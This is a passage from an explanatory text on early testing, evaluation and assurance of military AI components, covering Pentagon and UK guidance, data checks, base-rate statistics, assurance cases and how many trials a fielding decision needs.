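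So the most valuable early tests check the sensor, the data supply, the contract and the intended use, because these are the AI equivalents of the carrier's basic design. Testers can examine many of them with a crude model, long before the final one exists. Faults that retraining on existing data would fix are less urgent in terms of cost, and Menzies and colleagues suggest that small and medium-sized projects might reasonably carry some unresolved issues into later stages.

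That reasoning applies during development. Once a system is in use, a fault may do harm that far outweighs the cost of repairing it, and none of these cost-to-fix figures include that harm. For example, Patriot's over-broad criteria for recognising a missile may have been no harder to tighten after the Tornado shootdown, which killed the crew, than before it.

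## The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook: what early testing of an AI component involves

The February 2025 guidebook from the Pentagon's research and engineering office gives government test teams non-binding advice on testing AI components early. The Department of Defense presents it as the test community's current consensus, which is weaker evidence for the methods than trials would be. Later editions are meant to cover generative AI (models that produce text or images) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) in more detail.

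The guidebook's ideas had appeared in earlier reports. The National Academies' 2023 study had described a cycle of retraining and retesting that continues after fielding. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress requested, examined hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and AI, and concluded that test methods must mature alongside the technology. The board wanted continuous testing instead of testing tied to purchasing milestones. It also wanted testers to use what units learn about a system after formal testing ends. The guidebook summarises four test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which cover the model alone, its integration into a system, its use by people, and its performance in realistic missions.

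### Requirements that a test can settle

Testers start with the wording of the requirement. "Detects targets as well as humans" can't be tested until someone decides whether it means the best human or the average one, and peak or typical performance. The Department of Defense warns against comparative requirements of this kind. Human performance varies widely on the tasks that AI is likely to take over, and a model's performance can shift with small changes in its surroundings. A testable version would specify the target, the range, the weather, the share of targets the detector must find, and the number of false alarms per hour that a crew can tolerate.

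Policy requirements also have to be turned into hypotheses that a test could refute. For example, a Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers have to ask whether the programme can afford the test, because a model that reacts to small changes may need far more test points than a conventional component.

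The behaviour developers reward during training matters as much as the written requirement. The guidebook describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contractor's incentives depend on the share of attacks detected, the contractor will penalise missed attacks heavily in training, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that units cannot use it. A tester who reads the training objective can catch this before training begins. But officials can also fix their criteria too early. Developers often try several kinds of model before one works, and rigid criteria in a call for bids can make this harder.

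This stage produces criteria for later tests and a first judgement of feasibility. Testers can already ask whether enough relevant data exist, whether the vehicle can power and cool the computer, and whether people could do the work planned for them.

### Access to the data and the model

Most standard contract language predates the recent growth of machine learning, so "data" may not include the training images and "software" may not include the trained model. Officials may think they have bought the images and the model when they have not. Federal purchasing rules also include a presumption that the government will generally not pay for data. The Department of Defense wants testers to explain, before the call for bids, how much test time each kind of access would save. Officials could then invite bids at several levels of access and compare the prices.

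Besides the data and the model, testers need a record of how earlier versions performed, which helps them judge how much the next version might change. They also need instruments that log the model's inputs and outputs, which help them trace a failure to the model, the sensor or the operator. To save weight and power, developers often remove these instruments before fielding the system, so the contract has to specify whether they stay.

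Air Force developmental testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The contract determines which faults testers can find because it sets their access to the model. If they cannot feed their own inputs to the model, they have to infer its faults from the behaviour of the complete system, where a model error can look much like a camera fault.

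### Whether the data fit the mission

The Department of Defense divides checks on data into verification and validation. Verification determines whether the data are fit to train and test a model, which requires accurate labels, consistent formats, enough examples and no tampering by an adversary. Validation determines whether the data suit the mission. For example, a set of images might correctly label every vehicle as "vehicle" but be useless to a unit that must tell an ambulance from an armoured car.

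To check coverage, testers list the conditions in which the unit will operate and look for each one in the data. This could have exposed a shortage of urban scenes like those in which the German drone detector did badly. Too many examples of one thing can also cause errors. Engineers call it "giraffing" when a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none, because giraffes were so common in its training images.

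A data card makes these checks quicker. It is a short document in which developers record where the data came from, when and why they were collected, how they were altered, and what is wrong with them. The card should also identify synthetic data, which are computer-generated or computer-modified examples. Testers can compare the main patterns of variation in the synthetic and real examples. A large difference suggests that the model may be learning something that does not hold in the real world.

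Developers usually set aside 10 to 30 per cent of the data for testing, and some of that should go to independent testers. Developers must keep all of it out of training. If test examples reach the training set, which is called leakage, the model can score well by memorising them. Leakage is common with video when developers assign frames at random, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and will end up in both sets. Assigning each flight's footage entirely to training or to testing prevents this.

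Even without leakage, a test set that closely resembles the training set gives little evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions. If the two differ too much, the model fails and testers can't tell why. Researchers have proposed ways to measure the right degree of similarity but have not agreed on a method. The Pentagon requires its component organisations to verify, validate and accredit data, but had not issued official guidance on how to do this for machine learning by the time the guidebook appeared.

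Rare events are also hard to test. A set of images that represents a year of patrols might contain hardly any attacks, so testers would learn almost nothing about whether the model can recognise one. They need a test set with many more attacks than a patrol would meet. Such a set is good for finding misses, but some of its scores predict very poorly what an operator will see.

### Why a good score does not carry over

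Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the images that contain no target. Testers run it on 10,000 images, half of which contain a target. It finds 4,500 of the 5,000 targets and raises 250 false alarms, so about 95 per cent of its alarms are right.

A unit then takes the detector on patrol, where only 1 per cent of images contain a target. In 10,000 images, it finds 90 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 images without one. The detector and its two error rates are unchanged, but only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15 per cent.

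| Result per 10,000 images | Half contain a target | 1% contain a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Alarms that are right | 95% | 15% |
| All images judged correctly | 92.5% | 95% |

Testers call the share of targets found "recall" and the share of alarms that are right "precision". If a fraction *p* of images contain a target, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of empty images wrongly flagged, then:

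precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, false alarms from the many empty images outnumber correct alarms from the few that contain a target. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003. To keep 95 per cent of alarms correct on patrol, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, from one empty image in 20 to one in 2,000.

Overall accuracy, in the last row of the table, is a bad guide because it rises slightly on patrol even though most alarms are now wrong. A detector that never raised an alarm would score even higher, at 99 per cent. The Department of Defense gives the example of a useless model that is almost perfectly accurate because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

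An operator who learned to trust the alarms on the balanced test set would trust them far too much on patrol. To prevent this, testers can report recall and the false-alarm rate instead of precision alone, and calculate precision for the share of targets the unit expects to meet.

The example also assumes that the two error rates stay the same in all conditions, but the share of drones that the German detector missed varied between conditions. Testers should therefore measure both rates separately in each condition. This takes many more labelled images than a single average, because each condition must include enough targets to give a stable figure.

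Someone also has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. Common summary scores such as F1, which combines precision and recall, give both errors equal weight, but commanders rarely do. The guidebook suggests that developers train several versions of the model with different penalties for each kind of error and plot the results, so that people who know the mission can choose a version.

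### Searching for the worst case

Average scores, even when calculated separately for each condition, are a poor guide to rare and extreme errors. Engineers may call a model "robust" because its output barely changes when its input changes slightly, or because its worst performance is still acceptable. To test for the first kind of robustness, they slightly alter a typical input and compare the model's outputs for the two versions.

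Testers can change an input and check the effect on the output even when nobody knows the right answer, provided they know how the answer should change. For example, dimming a picture slightly should not make the component classify a lorry as a tank, and the estimated range should fall if a target moves closer. The software industry calls this metamorphic testing, and it is useful for AI because labelled test data are expensive.

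Testers search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test, which narrows the search to the inputs that cause the largest errors. The Department of Defense notes that the available tools for this need a simulated test environment that officials have already approved, which is one reason to start building the simulation early.

Whether a large model error matters to the mission depends on when it occurs. It may occur only in conditions that the unit rarely meets, or at the moment of attack. Developers can sometimes reduce the worst errors by accepting a lower average score. They can also use run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to simpler, more dependable software when it classifies the model's output as unsafe. This requires further tests to show that the monitor detects unsafe output in time and that the handover works.

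### Looking inside the model

A model can pass its tests by luck, since even a large test set covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Testers therefore want to know whether it gets the right answers for the right reasons. If every picture of a tank in the training set came from a desert range, a model might learn to recognise sand rather than tanks. It would do well on test pictures from the same range but fail on pictures of tanks in a forest.

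Several techniques can help to expose this. A saliency map shows which parts of an image would change the output most if they changed slightly, and in this case it might highlight the ground instead of the tank. Engineers can also retrain the model without one of its inputs and see how much its answers change. A third technique, LIME, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple equation that approximates the model's behaviour near that input. LIME doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, so it can be used on any type of model whose output is a number.

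These techniques give clues about where a model will work but can't guarantee it. The Department of Defense concedes that theory has not yet produced practical tools for predicting this. It also concedes that research on explaining AI has focused on explanations for users, which are of limited help in planning tests or diagnosing faults. If a saliency map highlights the sand in a picture of a tank, testers have good reason to collect forest pictures, but a map that highlights the tank is only weak evidence that the model will work in a forest.

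### Simulation and mathematical proof

Simulation lets testers try conditions that are too dangerous, rare or numerous to reproduce on a test range. The guidebook quotes an earlier Defense Science Board study of autonomy, which proposed running thousands of cases in simulation and then using real tests to check that simulated and real behaviour match at the extremes.

The approach is only as good as the simulation. A model may depend on some feature of real images that no human would notice and that the simulation's programmers did not think to include. A simulated sensor that delivers its images too promptly can also hide the kind of fault that repeated video frames cause in a tracker. The guidebook advises running the system's actual software in real time, since a simplified copy may lack the fault that testers are looking for. Testers can do this only if the contract provides the necessary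 rights to the software.

Simple simulations can run many more cases than detailed ones, which are slow. Testers can build several simulations at different levels of detail, using live tests to check the detailed ones and the detailed ones to check the simple ones. But live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions testers are interested in. Outside that part, testers can use a simulation to identify where a fault may lie, but not to establish that there is none.

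Formal methods can sometimes establish this by proving mathematically that software has a stated property for every input in a given range. For example, if engineers know that a certain combination of outputs would put an aircraft in danger, a tool can try to prove that no permitted input produces that combination. In 2018 researchers used a tool called Neurify to verify safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons, which is large enough for some safety-critical tasks but far smaller than a language model.

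Besides size, rounding also limits what formal methods can prove. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers, and many AI models round coarsely to save computing power. Engineers must also be able to define mathematically the property they want to prove. They can do this for a dangerous combination of control signals, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in a photograph. Formal methods are therefore better suited to a flight-control policy than to an image detector. They also work on the ordinary code around a model and can show, for example, that one component always delivers data in the format the next one requires.

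### Testing with users, and deciding how they will use it

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, CDAO advises engineers to integrate an AI component only after it has finished its stand-alone tests and the rest of the system is stable. Otherwise testers cannot tell whether the component or the rest of the system caused a failure. Engineers then add the component in stages. They might begin with a purely digital version of the system, then connect real hardware to the simulation, and later move to a prototype. Comparing results after each stage can reveal faults that appear only when the component and the system are combined, such as a detector that worked on clean test images but fails behind a dirty lens.

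Users should take part from the start, even if they can only try a mock-up of the screen. CDAO lists 13 aspects of human use to test, and several concern trust directly. Testers check whether operators can predict what the system will do and know its limits. They also measure whether operators rely on the system as much as its performance in each condition warrants. They should do this under both normal and heavy workloads, and with ordinary soldiers instead of engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews.

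The most useful evidence is a record of when operators accepted the system's output and when that output was right. This record can reveal overtrust and undertrust that a count of successful missions can hide, since a crew may succeed because it ignored a bad recommendation, or because it accepted one and was lucky. The methods are still immature, though. CDAO knows of no ready-made measure for the effect of AI explanations or for unexpected behaviour that arises when people and machines interact, and the guidebook describes the measures of human-machine teamwork as incomplete.

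What testers learn from users helps shape the concept of employment, which is the plan for who will use the system, for which tasks, and what they will do with its output. This plan affects how many errors are acceptable, even when the model and its scores stay the same. For the patrol detector, 85 wrong alarms in every hundred may be tolerable if the crew checks each alarm with a second camera and the checks are quick, but not if the crew fires on an alarm.

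Some plans assign a person to watch the AI and step in when it goes wrong, a safeguard that Hawley doubted after studying Patriot. For these plans, testers have to measure how soon the warning arrives and whether the person still reacts in time when overloaded, tired or bored. If people react too late, the service can redesign the display, hand the monitoring to software, or restrict the system to slower tasks. People also differ in how readily they trust machines, so the service may need to train or select its operators. Trying several designs with several plans early gives a programme alternatives if one combination fails later.

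### Analysis before there is a model

Some of the work on human use needs no model. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) of Synoptix, a British engineering company, propose a way to trace on paper the failures between people and AI.

Analysts first draw a diagram with one lane for the human and one for the machine. Each lane contains a decision loop with four stages (observe, orient, decide and act), which armed forces know from the work of the American strategist John Boyd. The two loops may run at very different speeds. Each arrow between the lanes marks a point where information passes between human and machine, and where something could go wrong.

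For each arrow, analysts ask whether people will use the machine's output as its designer intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it. They also ask six questions about the machine:

- How often is its output acceptable?
- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Can a small change of input cause a large change of output?
- How does it handle uncertain inputs, and does it report its own uncertainty?
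- Does its performance decline gradually at the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

They then restate each possible failure in terms of the particular system, and follow it backwards to its causes and forwards to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary air-traffic system. They took the idea from a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. In their example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the software recommends where to place it in the queue. The controller can accept the recommendation or make a different plan.

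One arrow in the diagram shows the recommendation going to the controller. The recommended order might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it quickly enough, or at all. The software would then fail to save time when time matters most. If this happens repeatedly, some controllers may start to ignore every recommendation, including the good ones (undertrust), while others may accept recommendations they do not understand (overtrust).

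The researchers trace the problem back to two possible causes: unusual data at the edge of the software's range, and a recommended order that shifts with every small change in input. Engineers have a familiar remedy for the second. A light that turns green above 50 and red below it will flicker when the reading hovers around 50. If it turns green at 55 and goes back to red only at 45, it stays steady. The landing software could similarly keep its recommendation until a new one was clearly better. For the first cause, the software could warn the controller when it nears the edge of its range, although the researchers admit this edge may be hard to detect.

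The method produces a list of things to measure once a prototype exists, such as how many times a minute the recommendation changes and how long controllers take to understand it. Like Hawley's warnings about Patriot, it doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. It also depends on the analysts' imagination, and the researchers have not compared its predictions with faults that later appeared in a real system.

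### What binding policy requires

Programme managers do not have to follow any of this advice. For that reason, GAO reviewed only binding policy, not guidance, when it examined whether the Pentagon requires early testing. Its December 2025 report covers weapons in general rather than AI, but the same rules apply to a weapon with an AI component.

The Pentagon's rules are inconsistent on whether testers should help shape the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying a system. Its instruction on operational testing states that they should in every type of programme. Its instruction on developmental testing provides for this only in software programmes and in a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. This leaves out major programmes, of which there are 79, with a planned investment of about $2.3 trillion. The Air Force and the Army fill the gap with their own policies, but the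 Navy does not.

Pentagon policy gives other early practices even less backing. It requires repeated rounds of testing for software programmes, but other programmes have to repeat only their cybersecurity tests. It calls for user feedback during testing only in urgent purchases.

Practice can also fall short of policy. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes GAO studied said they had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, and some programmes set up their test team only after the strategy was complete. By then it may be too late for testers to influence the contract and so secure the data and the model. Navy testers said managers have little incentive to approach them early, because many prefer to delay testing while they deal with other problems. GAO did not choose the eight programmes to be representative, so they do not show how common the problem is.

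Most of GAO's 13 recommendations were for the Pentagon and the services to write early tester involvement, repeated testing and continuing user feedback into policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Under the rejected recommendation, the Navy's testers would have had to use formal agreements on how users give feedback throughout testing. The Navy replied that its policy already requires programmes to work with fleet operators, but GAO did not accept this as equivalent.

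Some agencies agreed only with reservations. The Air Force accepted all three of its recommendations but argued that existing policy already satisfied two of them. The Pentagon's test offices said they had no authority to require tester input into acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its own policy, which it agreed to do. The Navy wanted to wait for the Pentagon. Officials also asked what the changes would cost and save. GAO gave no estimate and cited the practices of leading commercial companies instead, so its case for early testing rests more on analogy than on measured results in weapons programmes.

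In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Unlike the Pentagon's guidebook, it is a directive that defence organisations must follow.

The Pentagon may yet strengthen or weaken its testing rules. Its research and engineering office has drafted a revision that would involve testers in writing requirements, acquisition strategies and contracts. But in November 2025, a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements in order to field weapons faster. GAO had already finished its analysis and did not assess the memorandum's effects.

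## The assurance case: from early evidence to a decision to field

After two years, early testing may have given a programme scores on recorded images, thousands of simulated flights, a few hundred real ones and some trials with soldiers, all on different versions of the model. The official who decides whether to field the system needs to know what these results support together. An assurance case sets this out as a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two.

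Engineers developed the assurance case for dangerous industries, where they usually call it a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces it to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. In April 2025, staff from two research organisations and the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) proposed a version for military AI.

### Claims, evidence and argument

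"The detector misses at most 1 per cent of vehicles in daylight" is a claim, and 300 daylight flights might be the evidence for it. The argument explains why an official can use results from flights with that camera and that version of the model to judge the system that units will receive. Writers often leave the argument out because it seems obvious. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only an appearance of assurance, a danger that is greater with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves.

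Hawkins relies on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. In this model, the "warrant" is the reason why data support a claim. For the detector, the warrant might be that the test flights resembled real patrols, and a comparison of flight logs with patrol records could back it up. Toulmin also asked for a qualifier, which states how probable the claim is, and for rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would be false.

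A critic can therefore attack a case in two ways. Flights on which the detector missed 5 per cent of vehicles would contradict the claim. If the critic found that every test flight took place over the same training range, the claim might still be true, but the evidence would no longer support it. Testers easily overlook this second kind of weakness because no test has failed.

### The 2025 framework

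*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what it is meant to do, within a defined scope and without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. Every system has this top-level claim, and its developers work out what the claim means in their case. A system counts as assured once the relevant people have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it.

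The framework brings all the evidence into one case because the Pentagon's specialists tend to work separately. A cybersecurity team may check a robot for familiar software weaknesses without asking whether an enemy could fool its camera with a printed pattern. A safety board may approve the robot's mechanics without knowing that such a pattern could make it swerve, so the robot could pass both reviews and still be dangerous. Separate reviews also force developers to repeat tests and rewrite the same results for different offices, so Kapusta and colleagues expect a shared case to speed up fielding.

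Their process has three phases. In the first, "prepare for assurance", developers describe the mission, the system, its AI components, its users and its foreseeable misuse. They divide the top-level claim into sub-claims, then decide what evidence each one needs and how reviewers will judge it. They also write the rules for monitoring, retraining and retesting after fielding. They record all of this in an assurance plan, ideally early in development. Recording the criteria before the results are known makes it harder to adjust them to suit the results.

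In the "establish assurance" phase, the team assesses the system, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked, then starts again. The team looks for hazards or tests single components in early rounds, and measures performance in realistic conditions in later ones. Each round adds evidence to the case. The phase ends when the people named in the plan accept the case for the top-level claim.

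"Maintain assurance" lasts as long as the system is in use. The team monitors performance, watches for drift, collects operators' feedback, and controls which version is installed where. It reassesses the system regularly, after major changes, and when unexpected risks appear. Acceptance lapses if the system operates outside its scope, stops being effective, or becomes too risky.

The framework does not specify acceptable performance levels, test methods or responsibilities. Kapusta and colleagues concede that programmes need more detail to apply it, and they do not describe any system to which it has been applied.

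### A worked case: a vehicle detector on a drone

In an invented example, a small army drone carries a camera and a detector that draws boxes around vehicles on an operator's screen. The operator looks at each box before reporting a vehicle. The army wants to use the drone in daylight, over open country and towns, to prompt operators to look, but never as proof that an area is empty. The top-level claim of the assurance case is that, used this way, the detector helps operators find vehicles without an unacceptable risk of misses or false reports.

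| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence applies |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1% of vehicles | 300 passes over vehicles in open country and 25 in towns, with no misses | Testers copied heights, routes and vehicle types from patrol records |
| Each box appears in the right place within half a second | Bench tests with the real camera, radio and display, then measurements on 40 flights | The unit will receive the same hardware and software |
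| Operators check the boxes and reject the false ones | Trials with ordinary soldiers under light and heavy workloads | The soldiers had the same training and duties as the unit's operators |

The evidence is insufficient for towns. The detector missed nothing there, but 25 successes are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 11 per cent. The case therefore supports the 1 per cent claim only in open country, and the developers restrict the permitted use accordingly. They could also program the display to show a warning whenever the drone is over a built-up area, since a busy operator may forget a limit that appears only in a manual.

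### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most *p*, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. With no failures, that means:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

A limit of 1 per cent requires 299 trials, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. The 300 passes over open country are just enough for the 1 per cent limit, but a single miss would have raised that requirement to 473 trials.

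A detector that missed 1 per cent of vehicles would pass the 299-trial test, which allows no misses, about one time in 20. Better detectors would also often fail. One that missed 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time, and one that missed 0.1 per cent would pass 74 per cent of the time. A developer who expects to pass therefore needs a detector much better than the requirement.

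The formula holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Passes over parked lorries reveal little about how well the detector finds moving ones. The model, the camera and the software between them also have to stay the same during the test and afterwards. An enemy who studies the detector and paints vehicles to fool it will not present a fair sample, so testers also need to search deliberately for weaknesses.

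The trials must be independent too. Suppose the 300 passes came from only ten flights, and the light and weather on each flight decided the result of every pass on it. The testers would in effect have ten results, which are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability* (Salako, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see how much their confidence falls.

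Such calculations do not suit every system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British Ministry of Defence, concludes that they are therefore unlikely ever to be mandatory, but are useful for managing risk where they do fit. They fit the drone well because each pass is short and has a clear result.

### What retraining does to the evidence

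Suppose the developers now retrain the detector on new images. The 300 passes tested a model that the unit will no longer use. If the new version is very similar, discarding the results would be wasteful, but counting them in full would mean assuming that retraining had done no harm.

Bayesian statistics offers a compromise. Testers start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before any trials. After *s* successes and no failures, there is a 95 per cent probability that the success rate is above:

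*L* = 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

With 300 successes, this lower bound is 99.0 per cent. If the testers count each old success as 0.3 of a new one, *s* falls to 90 and the bound to 96.8 per cent. The new detector may well be better than the old one, but the testers know less about it. They need 208 new trials without a failure to bring the bound back to 99 per cent.

| Weight given to each old success | Old successes counted | Lower bound on success rate | New failure-free trials needed for 99% |
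|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 99.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 98.0% | 148 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 96.8% | 208 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 90.8% | 268 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 298 |

The weight largely determines the result. There is no formula for it, so it is a judgement that needs its own argument in the assurance case. Developers in a hurry have a reason to prefer a high weight. Testers could support a high weight by running both versions on the same recorded flights and showing that their outputs rarely differ. If the new version misses vehicles that the old one found, or if the camera has changed as well, the weight should be much lower. The weight may also need to vary with conditions, since retraining on woodland images could improve the detector in woods and make it worse in fields.

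The uniform prior is also a choice, so Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst result across a collection of such problems rather than rely on one convenient starting point. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a related method for a system that replaces an older one. Assessors must have evidence that the replacement is "no worse", and can then use the method to work out conservatively what the old system's record implies for the new one. A claim of "no worse" is easier to argue about than a weight of 0.3, because testers can try to refute it.

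### Combining simulation, laboratory and field results

Real flights are expensive, so most of the evidence about a detector will come from other sources. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should treat all the evidence as one "body of evidence" that grows throughout development. Their example is a drone that finds, tracks and maps people and vehicles. They obtained evidence of differing realism by blurring the video, filming from a cheap drone and a better one, and comparing video game footage with war footage.

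A map of the detector's errors showed that most occurred near the edges of the picture. A contractor could share a summary like this without revealing proprietary data, and government testers would know to fly passes in which vehicles cross the edge of the picture. Seif and colleagues also ask developers to document how realistic each source is and how its results relate to the others. They conclude that the mathematical methods for combining the sources still have to be adapted to AI.

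Robotics researchers have since tried one such method. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference, in which testers run many cases in simulation and a few both in simulation and in reality. The paired cases reveal the simulator's average error, which the testers then remove:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired cases

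A less reliable detector might succeed on 97 per cent of 2,000 simulated passes. On 100 further passes that testers both simulate and fly, it succeeds 98 times in simulation and 93 times on the real drone. The simulator overstates the success rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 92 per cent. Testers who pooled all the results would have reported almost 97 per cent.

The simulator's value depends on whether it predicts individual passes correctly. If the five extra successes were its only mistakes, the margin of error is about 4.3 points either way, compared with 5.0 from the 100 flights alone. If it had wrongly predicted seven successes and two failures, the correction would be the same but the margin would be 5.8 points, so the testers would have done better to use the flights alone. The correction also applies only to conditions that the paired flights covered.

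Testers should judge realism separately for each claim, because field results are not always the best evidence. For the claim that boxes reach the screen within half a second, a bench test may be better than a flight because engineers can repeat the same radio dropout a hundred times.

Evidence from several sources can also share a flaw. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking for dependence and common causes of failure. If developers built the simulated landscapes from the training images, and those images contain no snow, good scores in simulation and on recorded images won't show how the system performs in winter. Agreement between the two sets of scores would be weak evidence, like the agreement between Patriot batteries that were tracking the same false missile.

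Some researchers calculate a single level of confidence for the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support a technique with a single example that gives a plausible answer. An official is better off with a separate result for each sub-claim, including the weak ones.

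### Keeping the evidence current

Military hardware lasts for decades, but Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, expect the AI models it carries to change within days or hours. People who maintain an assurance case by hand may not keep up, a difficulty that *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) also describes. The alternative is a continuous record, in which testers store each result with the model version, training data, camera, software and conditions that produced it, and link it to the sub-claims it supports. When something changes, they can look up which results depended on it. For the drone, the record might give these answers:

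| Change | Miss rate | Delivery of boxes | Operators' checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Discount and retest | Check processing speed | Retest if the errors have moved |
| New camera | Retest | Retest | Retest if the picture looks different |
| New display software | Still valid | Retest | Retest |
| Use as proof that an area is empty | Set a stricter limit | Still valid | Retest |

A change of use reopens parts of the case even if nobody has touched the software.

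Field use provides more evidence about false alarms than about misses. An operator who checks a false detection learns that it was false, but a vehicle the detector missed may go unnoticed. To estimate how many vehicles the detector misses, someone has to review a sample of the recorded video by hand.

Constant retesting also raises the chance that a system passes by luck. If developers submit ten versions that each miss 1 per cent of vehicles, and each version takes the 299-trial test afresh, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The record therefore has to include the failed attempts. Checking the results every day and stopping when they are favourable similarly raises the chance of a lucky pass.

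"Anytime-valid" statistics avoid the problem of stopping early. A tester places imaginary bets against the hypothesis that the miss rate is 1 per cent or more, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 1 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, the tester's stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever growing twentyfold, so growth of that size is good evidence against the hypothesis whenever it happens. One reasonable way of betting reaches that point after 373 passes without a miss, or after 573 passes and one miss. This takes longer than the 299-trial test, but testers can watch the results as they arrive and a miss does not end the test. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines this approach with simulation, which could reduce the number of real trials, although its demonstrations use synthetic data.

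Official rules and contracts do not yet fully provide for changes to a model. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* observes that Britain's directive on military AI requires continuing assurance whenever anyone modifies a model, but that this requirement has not yet become concrete contract terms. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) checked the Pentagon's software purchasing rules and related guidance against a scenario involving AI for targeting. The rules and guidance explicitly supported test planning but only partly specified how to detect drift or when to retrain. Until the rules improve, testers can ask whether a programme has a procedure for swapping the model and, if it has none, request a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live testing, as Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) suggest in *Measuring and Influencing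 Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*.

### Fielding, fielding with limits, or waiting

The evidence does not support fielding the drone over towns at the 1 per cent standard. To meet that standard in towns, testers would need another 274 passes without a miss, which would take about two weeks at 20 passes a day. The official can wait, or release the drone now for open country only and extend its use if the town tests go well.

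To meet a stricter standard and show a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent in open country, testers would need 2,695 more passes, or about 135 days of flying. By then the developers would probably have retrained the model, and much of the evidence would count for less. If a model changes every month, flight tests at this rate cannot support such a strict claim about any version. The service would have to accept a weaker claim, retrain less often, or depend more on the operator's own search of the picture.

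Waiting makes sense only if it will produce evidence that could change the decision, and in the meantime units must manage with what they have. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the directive that CSIS discusses, allows testers to hold a new system to the existing performance targets where those are still acceptable. If soldiers watching plain video miss 20 per cent of the vehicles in towns, a detector that might miss 11 per cent could still help them. This would justify a different claim, with a looser limit on missed vehicles, but the claim would hold only if the soldiers kept searching the video themselves.

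Limits can restrict where, when or for what purpose a unit uses a system. Haddon-Cave, a judge who investigated a British military air accident, endorsed this approach in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said that no system is absolutely safe and most enter service with limitations, so a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and state where more work is needed. Under the British directive, the seniority of the approving official depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. Decisions involving the gravest risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must withdraw it until it has been reviewed.

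Operators need a shorter version of these findings. The directive requires training that covers a system's limitations and helps users to calibrate their trust in different conditions. For the drone, the main points are that the boxes are dependable over open country by day, that nobody yet knows how dependable they are over towns, and that a screen without boxes never proves the area is empty.

### Cases written to confirm a decision

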